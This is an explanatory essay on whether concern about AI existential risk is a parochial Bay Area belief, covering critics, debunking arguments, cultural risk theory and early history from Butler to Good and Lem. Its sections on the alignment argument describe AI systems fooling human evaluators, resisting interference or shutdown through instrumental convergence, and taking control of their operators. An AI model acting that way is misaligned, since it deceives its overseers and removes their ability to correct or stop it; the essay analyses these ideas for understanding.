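# Is concern about AI existential risk a parochial Silicon Valley worldview?

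## The charge and the background needed to judge it

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this sense in *Existential Risks* (2002). His definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style state that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. AI x-risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk large enough to deserve priority now.

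Critics often call concern about AI existential risk parochial, saying it reflects the outlook of a small subculture in the San Francisco Bay Area and not the state of the world. Defenders reply that those concerned include scientists with no tie to that subculture, signatories from many countries and a number of governments.

The dispute entered American politics in September 2026, when several AI leaders called for slower development and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has helped fund AI safety work. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

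### The argument from capable systems to extinction

Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and the training signal captures only part of what developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, describes two ways this can go wrong. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

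The worry is about misaligned systems that can make long plans and act on them without help, which could do far more harm than a misaligned game-player. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard reasoning, known as instrumental convergence: an agent that pursues almost any goal hard enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because all of these help with the goal. The reasoning does not require malice or a survival instinct, since being switched off would stop the agent from finishing its task.

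Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop such a system. For this to happen, the system would have to be capable enough to get its way and have a propensity to use its abilities against its overseers, and people would have to deploy it with enough access to do damage. Competition makes careless deployment more likely, since safeguards take time and money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has almost the same definition of loss of control as the international report, but the people who draft such documents read one another's work, so the similarity is weak evidence about where the idea came from.

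People who expect extinction add two assumptions. The first is that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, so that machine abilities far exceed human ones before anyone can correct a mistake. The second is that a system with a large enough goal would use the land, energy and materials that people need to live, and people would die as a side effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critical essay, traces the theory behind the recent warnings to I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

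Others who worry are less certain. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, recounts with some dismay that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Other experts find the scenario implausible, either because they doubt AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

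Experiments have not settled the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that bear on loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave much assurance that laboratory results carry over to real use. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade applies to systems that developers have long since surpassed. Three of the six authors also list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Critics mean ties like this when they speak of a subculture.

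### Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The rationalist community is the network that grew around Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong, with a centre in the Bay Area. Its members try to reason more accurately, often by putting numerical probabilities on their beliefs. The danger of AI has been one of their main subjects from early on. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president.

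Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, began in England. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI safety became a major cause later, and many members now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A 2024 survey by the movement's online forum found that members were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4.

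Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. It has stronger and weaker versions, and people on the two sides of this dispute often mean different ones. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argue that far-future effects matter most, both to the value of our options and to what we ought to do. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), describe longtermism more mildly as the view that a person alive in the far future should count as much as a person alive today. Someone could accept this milder view and still spend everything on present problems if they thought nobody could foresee what will help people in a thousand years.

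The three groups overlap heavily, but an effective altruist can give to malaria charities and have no opinion about AI. Someone can also fear AI without having heard of any of these groups.

### The charge as its critics put it

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, published one of the more careful versions of this charge. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risk seriously, and they accept that future people matter. But they object to how effective altruists and longtermists arrive at their priorities, and they think these schools attract outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's technological ambitions.

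Loi and colleagues' first complaint is about determinism. If a debate starts from the premise that superintelligence is coming, the only question left is how to align it with human values, and citizens never get to ask whether anyone should build it. This complaint fits some of the people they quote, such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who said that his company now knew how to build human-level AI, but it fits others badly. The paper's footnotes cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* as a pessimistic example of determinism, yet he called there for a complete shutdown of AI development, and presumably he thinks a shutdown is possible.

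The complaint about false precision concerns expected value calculations, which multiply the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth ten billion lives in expectation. That is more than the number of people now alive, so by this measure it outweighs the benefit of any hospital or human-rights law. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgments about an event without precedent, which nobody can check against repeated trials as they could with a coin. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with short, simple causal chains. For example, human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to cooperate against some later threat to everyone, but they think this path gets less attention because it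 is hard to model. They concede that this suspicion needs empirical research.

They add that the arithmetic only appears neutral. Almost everybody agrees that extinction is bad, so a programme to prevent it seems apolitical. But the calculation can include only values that add up across people. On a Kantian view, dignity and rights do not, so they are left out without anyone having argued against them.

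Loi and colleagues' evidence on influence is weaker than their philosophical argument. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in EA, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure they take from a 2023 post on LessWrong. They also describe a fellowship programme through which Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators in charge of the US Senate's forums on AI. This shows that Open Philanthropy had access, but not what the fellow advised or whether the senator's views changed. Their suggestion that AI companies neglect nearer harms relies on an informal look at job advertisements from August 2025. Their claim that EA and longtermism were compatible with the political activity of the current US administration looks weaker now, because a year after they wrote it that administration was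 denouncing EA by name.

Other critics focus more on who the worried people are. Bristow and colleagues set out both sides' stereotypes without endorsing them. One complaint they record is that AI safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who fix on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues that the concept of existential risk is itself biased, because societies differ in how exposed and vulnerable they are, and poorer countries could therefore face existential dangers unrelated to superintelligence.

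Harsher versions of the charge treat the belief as a creed. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) writes of an "AI cult" and draws on the TESCREAL thesis, in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group seven movements, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, into one ideology. Maréchal's main target is the hope that superintelligence will solve all human problems. This matters because critics often group AI enthusiasts with people who worry about AI, and evidence about who fears AI does not show who hopes to merge with it.

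### Marketing and geopolitics

A separate accusation is that AI companies spread the fear because they benefit from it. Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Bristow and colleagues list possible benefits to the companies. Talk of world-ending power makes a product sound impressive, which helps attract investors and recruits. Heavy regulation can lock in large firms' advantages, and debate about rogue machines takes up time legislators might have spent on copyright, privacy or pay.

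All of that could be true of people who do not believe the warnings, whereas the parochialism charge assumes sincere belief. Torres made this distinction in an AFP report that the Taipei Times carried in 2023, describing Yudkowsky as a true believer but attributing much of the wider extinction debate to profit.

Some evidence counts against the accusation that concern about AI risk is a sales pitch but not against the accusation that it is parochial. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Such admissions don't fit a sales pitch well, but both men worked in the milieu that the parochialism charge describes.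 Ball shifts from the first accusation to the second when he suggests that the technology giants now seem to believe their own myth.

The geopolitical charge is that AI x-risk concern serves American power by giving a reason to keep advanced AI in American hands. Chinese state media make a version of this charge. The journalist Karen Hao comes close to it in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), where she argues that fear of rogue AI lets a few developers claim that they must have "supreme control" over the technology, and urges countries of the Global South to reject Silicon Valley's vision. She criticizes a handful of companies more than the US government. Officials in Washington make the opposite complaint, that AI safety thinking would let China overtake the United States. To judge the charge, one would ask which countries gain from the rules that worried people propose. Those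 rules could benefit the United States even if the worry had arisen independently in every country.

### Four claims inside the parochialism charge

Critics who call AI x-risk concern parochial may mean any of four things, and each can be true or false alone.

The origin claim is that the idea began in one place and everyone else took it from there. One can test this by looking for people who reached the same conclusion before the Bay Area community existed, or without contact with it. A local origin would change how much weight to give the number of people who agree, because a thousand signatories who all learned the argument from the same few writers are much weaker evidence than a thousand who worked it out for themselves. It would not make the idea wrong. Bristow and colleagues point out that a field with objectionable beginnings can still develop in a valuable direction.

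The membership claim is that one subculture still supplies most of the people who hold the concern and most of the money behind it. Testing this means defining membership first, then counting believers and funders inside and outside the subculture. The definition can decide the result. For example, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, one of the first effective altruists. Scribner reports deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, but says Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied the AI safety community as a social network with its own ways of producing knowledge.

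The content claim is that the argument for concern about AI existential risk works only for people who share values or assumptions peculiar to Silicon Valley culture, such as strong longtermism or a utilitarian habit of adding up lives. One can test this claim by writing out the premises and checking whether somebody who rejects those values could still accept every step. Most of what Loi and colleagues say concerns this claim. They show that one argument for the conclusion relies on contested moral calculations, which leaves open whether there are other arguments that don't.

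The most fundamental charge is that concern about AI existential risk does not track the truth. A belief tracks the truth if people are more likely to hold it when it is true than when it is false. Critics who call the concern culturally contingent argue that people in Silicon Valley would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, which is what philosophers call a debunking argument. The test is whether worried people raise and lower their estimates as evidence about AI systems comes in, and whether people from elsewhere revise theirs in the same direction when they see the same evidence.

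## What would count as evidence of cultural contingency

Where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after dozing by a fire and dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Benzene does have a ring structure, but chemists accept this because of experiments that have nothing to do with the dream. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of its source. A critic would commit it by arguing that AI cannot endanger humanity because the people who popularised the idea that it can wrote for Californian websites.

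The origin of a belief matters when people accept it on someone else's word. Few people who worry about AI have worked through the technical arguments. They rely on others who have, as everyone does for most of what they know, so it is reasonable to ask how those others reached their view.

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with an everyday example in which he thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Similarly, a researcher might worry about AI because she watched a model deceive its testers. If she worries only because her housemates do, that explains her belief but gives her no reason for it, unless the housemates know something relevant.

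### Cohen's choice of graduate school

In 1961 G. A. Cohen, later a political philosopher, chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is ("some bachelors live in Oxford"). Harvard philosophers tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) recounts that this came to disturb Cohen, because he suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

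Cohen had the same worry about the Marxism of his childhood. He proposed that it is irrational to keep a belief once you realise that a different upbringing would have given you a rival one. A discussion of Cohen in New Left Review calls this strained, since few people would call their beliefs irrational just because a case they have never heard might be equally strong. That reply works for people who have never heard the rival case, but not for those at Oxford and Harvard, who had all heard both. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot rejects Cohen's argument as fallacious.

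If Cohen were right without qualification, hardly any belief would be justified, since nearly all of them owe something to family, school or country. Vavova therefore asks separately whether an influence is irrelevant and whether it makes error likely, two questions that accusations of bias usually combine. An influence is irrelevant if it helped to produce a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. In one of her examples, a woman's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her views on gay rights. An influence can be irrelevant in this sense without making error likely.

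Some philosophers deny that such discoveries should ever change anyone's mind. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could count herself lucky that her upbringing had led her to it. Vavova answers that evidence about one's reliability is still evidence. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

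According to Vavova, White thinks that an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying only because it draws attention to disagreement. On this view, telling somebody "you just believe that because you live in Berkeley" adds nothing to the observation that equally informed people elsewhere think otherwise. One would then only need to count those people and check how much they know. Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt their beliefs even when nobody disagrees, for instance if they discover that a dictator has brainwashed the entire population. If she is right, worldwide agreement that AI is dangerous would not by itself answer the parochialism charge, because people everywhere might share a bias, perhaps from watching the same films.

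### When the discovery should lower confidence

Vavova bases her own account on an imagined experiment. You watch a video, read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then write to say that half the participants saw a video containing subliminal cues, which made them read the data as favourable. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reply that pet therapy obviously works and that you therefore saw the video without the cues, because that reply assumes the belief in question.

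The experimenter has no special reason for doubt. She could also have been secretly manipulated, but only in the sense that anyone could, whereas you have learned that there is a 50 percent chance it happened to you. Vavova concludes from this that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. By "independent" she means that you must set aside both the belief and the arguments that led you to it.

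Whether Cohen should have lost confidence in his view depends on what he knew about the two universities. Suppose he knew that the chef at one of them was putting belief-distorting drugs in the food, but not which one. He would be in the same position as the participant in the experiment. Suppose instead that Harvard's leading philosopher was very charismatic and Oxford's was dull. Harvard students would then be more likely to have copied their teacher, and Cohen could keep his view. In reality, he thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers. Since they disagreed, one of them had to be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he should have lost some confidence.

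A stricter rule would require people to give up any belief unless they could show independently that they were reliable about it. White suspected that demands of this kind lead to general scepticism, and Vavova agrees that this one does, because nobody can check all their beliefs at once without relying on any of them. Her weaker rule puts the burden on whoever raises the doubt. Critics who point out that people worried about AI come from a particular place must therefore also give some reason to think that the place distorts judgment on this question.

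A programmer moves to Berkeley, joins a rationalist reading group and comes to think that AI might kill everyone. She realises that she probably wouldn't be worried if she had taken a job in Toulouse. Whether this should trouble her depends on how well she thinks people in each place judge such questions, leaving aside their conclusions about AI. If her group gives status to members who make frightening predictions, or defers to a few admired writers, she has reason to doubt herself. It would be reassuring if the group had a good record of forecasting other events. If she thinks people in both places have equally good judgment, she is in Cohen's position and should become less sure, as should her counterpart in Toulouse.

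Her case is harder to judge than Cohen's. He chose Oxford on a whim, so his opinion of analytic truths cannot explain why he went there, but people often join AI safety groups because they already worry about AI. A strong link between membership and worry may therefore reflect who joins, and be little evidence of how membership affects people. To separate these explanations, one would want to know what members thought before they joined.

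### The test as a likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a group's concern should count as evidence. One compares how likely the group would be to worry if the risk were real with how likely it would be to worry if it were not:

odds after = odds before × P(concern if the risk is real) / P(concern if it is not)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The formula is meaningful only if "the risk is real" is a definite claim, such as that advanced AI will end in extinction or permanent loss of control unless people make a large effort to prevent it.

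Suppose you start with a 10 per cent probability that the risk is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then hear that a group of habitual worriers is concerned. They would have worried with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.8 if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 9, which raises the probability only to about 11 per cent.

Now suppose the group worries selectively, with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and the probability rises to 40 per cent. The selective group is less likely than the habitual worriers to notice a real danger, but its concern is far better evidence because it rarely raises false alarms.

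A belief is wholly culturally contingent when the ratio is 1, and it tracks the truth when the ratio is above 1. Even the habitual worriers' beliefs track the truth a little, so the serious disagreement is about how far above 1 the ratio is. The ratio may differ between a Berkeley reading group, a government laboratory and the general public.

A successful debunking argument lowers the ratio. Suppose you raised your estimate from 10 to 40 per cent because a group was worried and you thought its members worried selectively. A critic then convinces you that they would have worried anyway. Your estimate should fall back to about 11 per cent, but you have no reason to go lower, because learning that a witness is unreliable does not show that the testimony is false. The critic's argument does not affect whatever supported the original 10 per cent, such as experiments on AI systems or the argument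 from instrumental convergence. Many people would think that an 11 per cent chance of losing everything deserved priority.

The starting probability in any such calculation must not already include the group's opinion, or the same testimony counts twice. Multiplying the ratios of several groups also requires knowing that they formed their views independently.

The numbers here are invented. Nobody can rerun history with harmless AI to see whether people in Berkeley would still have worried. A group's response to other alleged dangers gives some idea of the denominator. People who have predicted disaster from every new technology would probably have predicted it from AI even if it were harmless, whereas people who campaign for nuclear power and genetically modified crops but fear AI are more selective. This is still rough evidence, since someone may judge reactors well and machine learning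 badly.

### Cultural theories of risk

The charge of parochialism has a respected precedent in social science. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that no society can attend to every danger, and that people choose which dangers to worry about in ways that support their way of life. Douglas had done fieldwork among the Lele, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele suffered from many tropical diseases but focused on a few misfortunes, including lightning strikes and barrenness, which they linked to particular kinds of wrongdoing.

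Douglas and Wildavsky thought that Americans did much the same. They tried to explain the rapid growth of alarm about pollution in the United States by looking at how environmental groups were organised. A voluntary group with little hierarchy cannot easily stop its members from leaving, but a hidden, irreversible danger caused by rich and powerful outsiders gives them a reason to stay. Hierarchical organisations worry more about disorder and foreign enemies, and people who live by market competition tend to see risk as opportunity.

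Their evidence was mostly historical and interpretive, but later researchers turned the theory into questionnaires. The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who call their version cultural cognition, placed people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Their best-known result, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012, came from a survey of about 1,500 American adults. Hierarchical individualists saw little risk from climate change and egalitarian communitarians saw a lot, and the gap between them was widest among people with the most scientific knowledge and numeracy. If people dismissed climate change because they did not understand the science, those who scored higher should have been more worried and closer to agreement.

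An earlier experiment by Kahan's group is closer to the case of AI because it concerned nanotechnology, which most participants knew almost nothing about. Participants who received no information held similar views of it regardless of their cultural outlook. Those who read a balanced account of its risks and benefits divided along cultural lines. If opinions about AI follow the same pattern, more public information could produce more disagreement, and an early survey would miss it.

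Both theories have drawn strong criticism. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that scales of cultural worldview explained only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risks, often 10 per cent or less. Culture may therefore influence which risks people fear without coming close to determining it. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments on politically motivated reasoning cannot show that the reasoning is motivated, because two people who start with different beliefs will judge the same new study differently even if both want only the truth. Similarly, a doctor who trusts a test will react differently to its result than one who doesn't.

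Critics of *Risk and Culture* also complained that it explained environmentalists' alarm without assessing whether the pollution was dangerous. Douglas later stressed that she took the dangers to be real and was explaining how people make them political. An organisation may need a threat to keep its members together even when the threat is real. So her theory offers a possible cause of concern, but it doesn't show how much more likely that concern would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

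Parts of the AI safety community fit the description of the voluntary group, because their members believe in a hidden, irreversible danger and blame powerful outsiders for it. But many of the people who worry about AI work inside the companies that build it, so they are not protesters on the margins. The individualist category also poses a problem for critics who, like Loi and colleagues, tie longtermism to Silicon Valley's ambitions. If these people are ambitious technologists who trust markets, cultural theory predicts that they should play down the dangers of a new technology. Their fear would then go against their culture, which would make it better evidence of a real danger than if they had always distrusted industry.

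### Unconcern has causes too

Anyone who uses culture to explain why some people fear AI has to allow that it may also explain why others don't. A techno-optimist may dismiss the risk because technology has usually made life better, or because her friends admire optimism. An engineer who has spent twenty years building AI systems may find it painful to think that the work endangers people. A sociologist may have learned from her field that talk of runaway machines distracts from corporate power.

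The same arithmetic applies to people who are slow to worry. Suppose they would be alarmed with probability 0.2 if the risk were real and 0.1 if it were not. If they stay calm, a starting probability of 10 per cent that the risk is real falls only to 9 per cent, because they would probably have stayed calm in either case. If they become alarmed, it rises to 18 per cent, which is higher than it could rise if habitual worriers were alarmed. If habitual worriers were calm about AI, the probability would fall further, from 10 per cent to about 5.

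Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can rationally keep a disputed belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. Someone who attributes every expert's worry to groupthink and every expert's calm to good sense will never find an opponent credible. Vavova's demand for independent reasons rules this out, because an expert's disagreement with you cannot itself be evidence of bias.

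Both sides argue this way in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said about AI on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, from 2018 to 2026. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models sorted each side's arguments by the causal story behind them, and some of these stories are about the opponents rather than AI.

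Two optimists said that a century of fiction about robot takeovers had taught the public to expect one. One guest attributed the fear to status anxiety among prominent men in science, who are used to being the smartest people around and dislike the idea of a smarter machine. Another compared it to a new religion, arguing that believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. The models grouped six pessimists under an explanation based on complacency and denial. In this account, people do not feel the danger because nothing terrible has happened yet, and researchers censor themselves or reason their way out of unsettling thoughts.

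None of these accounts is direct evidence about what AI systems will do. Films may well have shaped public fear, but they explain the views of survey respondents better than those of specialists who have read the experiments. Status anxiety is hard to test, and it could equally lead a researcher to insist that no machine will ever match her. Denial is similarly hard to test, because a pessimist can attribute it to anyone who remains unconvinced. Evidence for either explanation would have to show that people with the supposed motive judge AI differently from equally knowledgeable people without it.

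Koçak and colleagues have one finding of roughly this kind. Across all the AI topics in the podcast, not only extinction, guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. This may be because people play down the dangers of what they build, or because people who work with a technology every day know its limits. The host also chose the guests, so neither group is a fair sample of its profession. The finding counts against the accusation that AI companies are the main source of the fear, but it doesn't refute it, because a few executives who voice alarm could have a large effect.

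Most of the disagreement was about AI itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argued on the podcast that AI will improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, as they did with jet engines over decades. Asked the same question, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, because a self-modifying system would have to stay free of bugs forever, and extinction allows no second chance. If LeCun is right, much of the worry is mistaken wherever it came from. Refuting an argument in this way can show that its conclusion is unsupported or even false, which discrediting the people who believe it cannot do.

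To find such clashes across the whole debate, Koçak and colleagues had the models compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and identify the premises on which they conflicted. They then separated the basic conflicts from those that would disappear if an earlier one were resolved. On average, about 40 per cent of the basic conflicts concerned what causes what, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts, 11 per cent values, and the rest definitions. The researchers note that theories that trace disputes about risk to culture and moral values would not have predicted this pattern. An earlier project that brought opposing forecasters together for months also found that values were not the main source of disagreement.

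This counts somewhat against the content claim, that the argument persuades only people with peculiar values. But values caused less conflict than their share of the premises would predict only when the count was limited to basic conflicts. Across all conflicts, values came up about as often as expected. People are also more likely to leave values unstated than facts, and the models tried to fill in what speakers had left out but had no way to check with them. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, which supports the extraction more than the later sorting of conflicts.

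Another limit, more important for the parochialism charge, is that many of the podcast's guests on both sides come from the same American world of technology and science. They agree that extinction would be terrible and that the way to discuss it is to argue about probabilities, which could be exactly what a critic means by a shared culture. Comparing the optimists with the pessimists cannot reveal an assumption that both groups share.

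### What each hypothesis predicts

We can avoid choosing a standard after seeing the results by first describing how a culturally contingent belief would differ from one that tracks the truth. A single origin is weaker evidence of contingency than it seems. Most of the world learned the germ theory of disease from a small number of European laboratories, and the theory spread because it was right. It would be good evidence that a belief tracks the truth if people in different places reached it independently. If they learned it from others, that fits either hypothesis, and we then have to ask whether they checked it.

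The kinds of evidence also differ in weight. Most members of the public have no special knowledge of AI, so they would probably give much the same answers whether or not the danger is real. A worldwide survey could therefore show that concern extends far beyond the Bay Area without being much evidence either way about the danger itself. Researchers know more, but many have careers at stake. Changes of mind are the most direct evidence, especially when they follow a result the person didn't expect, because someone who would worry regardless of the evidence has no reason to worry less after good news.

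| Where to look | If concern is culturally contingent | If concern tracks the risk | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | The idea starts in one milieu and reaches others only through contact, money or media | People without contact reach it by thinking about the same technical problem | True ideas can also start in one place |
| Researchers | Worry depends on ties to the subculture, and equally expert outsiders are calm | Worry depends on knowledge of AI systems, with similar results in different countries | Worried people choose to study AI safety, and employers may discourage worry |
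| Publics | Worry is common only where the subculture's ideas circulate, or only when a survey question suggests it | People in many cultures name the danger unprompted, and informed people worry for relevant reasons | Films and global news can spread the same fear everywhere |
| Governments | Governments act only where members of the subculture advise or lobby them | Rival governments reach similar assessments through their own experts and accept some cost to act on them | Declarations are cheap, and officials copy one another's wording |
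| New evidence | Believers stay as worried as before, or become more so, whatever experiments find | Worry falls after reassuring results and rises after alarming ones, inside and outside the subculture | People may follow the mood of the news instead of the results |

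## Checking whether the idea arose in more than one place

Several people in New Zealand, Britain, Poland and elsewhere had the idea that AI could end humanity before a community formed around it in the Bay Area, so it did not begin there. Whether it arose independently in more than one place depends on how much of the modern argument these people had and whether they got it from one another.

The modern argument depends on machines that exceed human abilities, pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. A story in which mistreated robots rebel can also end in human extinction, but it doesn't involve that reasoning.

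### From Butler to Good

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's new theory to engines and watches. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines grow steadily more powerful and better at regulating themselves, until humans become "the inferior race". He did not expect extinction, because machines would still need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them, and would treat humans about as well as humans treat horses and dogs. He still called for every machine to be destroyed, and said that if people could not manage this, they were already enslaved.

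Butler's letter contains an argument that people would gradually lose control to machines by depending on them, but nothing about machines with the wrong goals. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper describing machines as extensions of the human body.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory's artificial workers grow in power and intelligence and kill every human except one. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline compiled while Muehlhauser was running Yudkowsky's institute, lists the play as an early treatment of robots as an existential risk. However, the robots revolt because they are exploited, which is not the modern reason for fearing that AI could cause human extinction.

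In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC radio talk that year, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that humans as a species would feel humbled even then. He called the danger remote, though not astronomically remote. He reasoned from the machines' superior ability to their taking control without explaining why they would want anything that conflicted with human wishes.

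Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), supplied much of that explanation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from existing programs, including one that learned checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who wrote it with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener inferred that a learning machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, so people who cannot interrupt it must be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

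In one of his examples, a bottle factory set to maximise production bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the game's rules did not match what the country wanted.

This is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. But Wiener's machine escapes control because it is fast and hard to understand, whereas the machine in the modern argument also has a reason to resist control. He also did not predict superintelligence, since he thought the brain would long remain better than machines at some level. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads him as suggesting that capable machines may try to reverse human control. A passage about clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters partly supports this reading, but most of Wiener's argument applies even to a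 machine with no interest in power.

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, added the idea of superintelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people.

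Good's better-known essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good opens the essay by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not mainly issuing a warning, although he conceded that humanity might become redundant. In 1998 he wrote that he had come to suspect "survival" should read "extinction".

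Good also saw why switching off the power might fail. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the machine recommends its own operators, later replaces them with robots, and has its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Good concluded that people must attend to the machine's motivation, and proposed an association to study the problem. So nearly every part of the modern argument was in print by 1970, mostly in the work of one man in Britain. There was some connection to California, because Good had presented part of the 1965 essay at a conference in Los Angeles.

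### Poland, the Soviet Union and China

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described in detail a case of failed oversight in *Summa Technologiae*, a book of speculative essays published in 1964. He imagined a country that hands its economy to a "black box", a regulator that learns from its mistakes and whose inner workings nobody understands. The regulator predicts that population growth will lower living standards, and plans to put a fertility-reducing chemical in the drinking water. Its designers require it to announce its plans and give a human board a "safety brake", so the board stops it.

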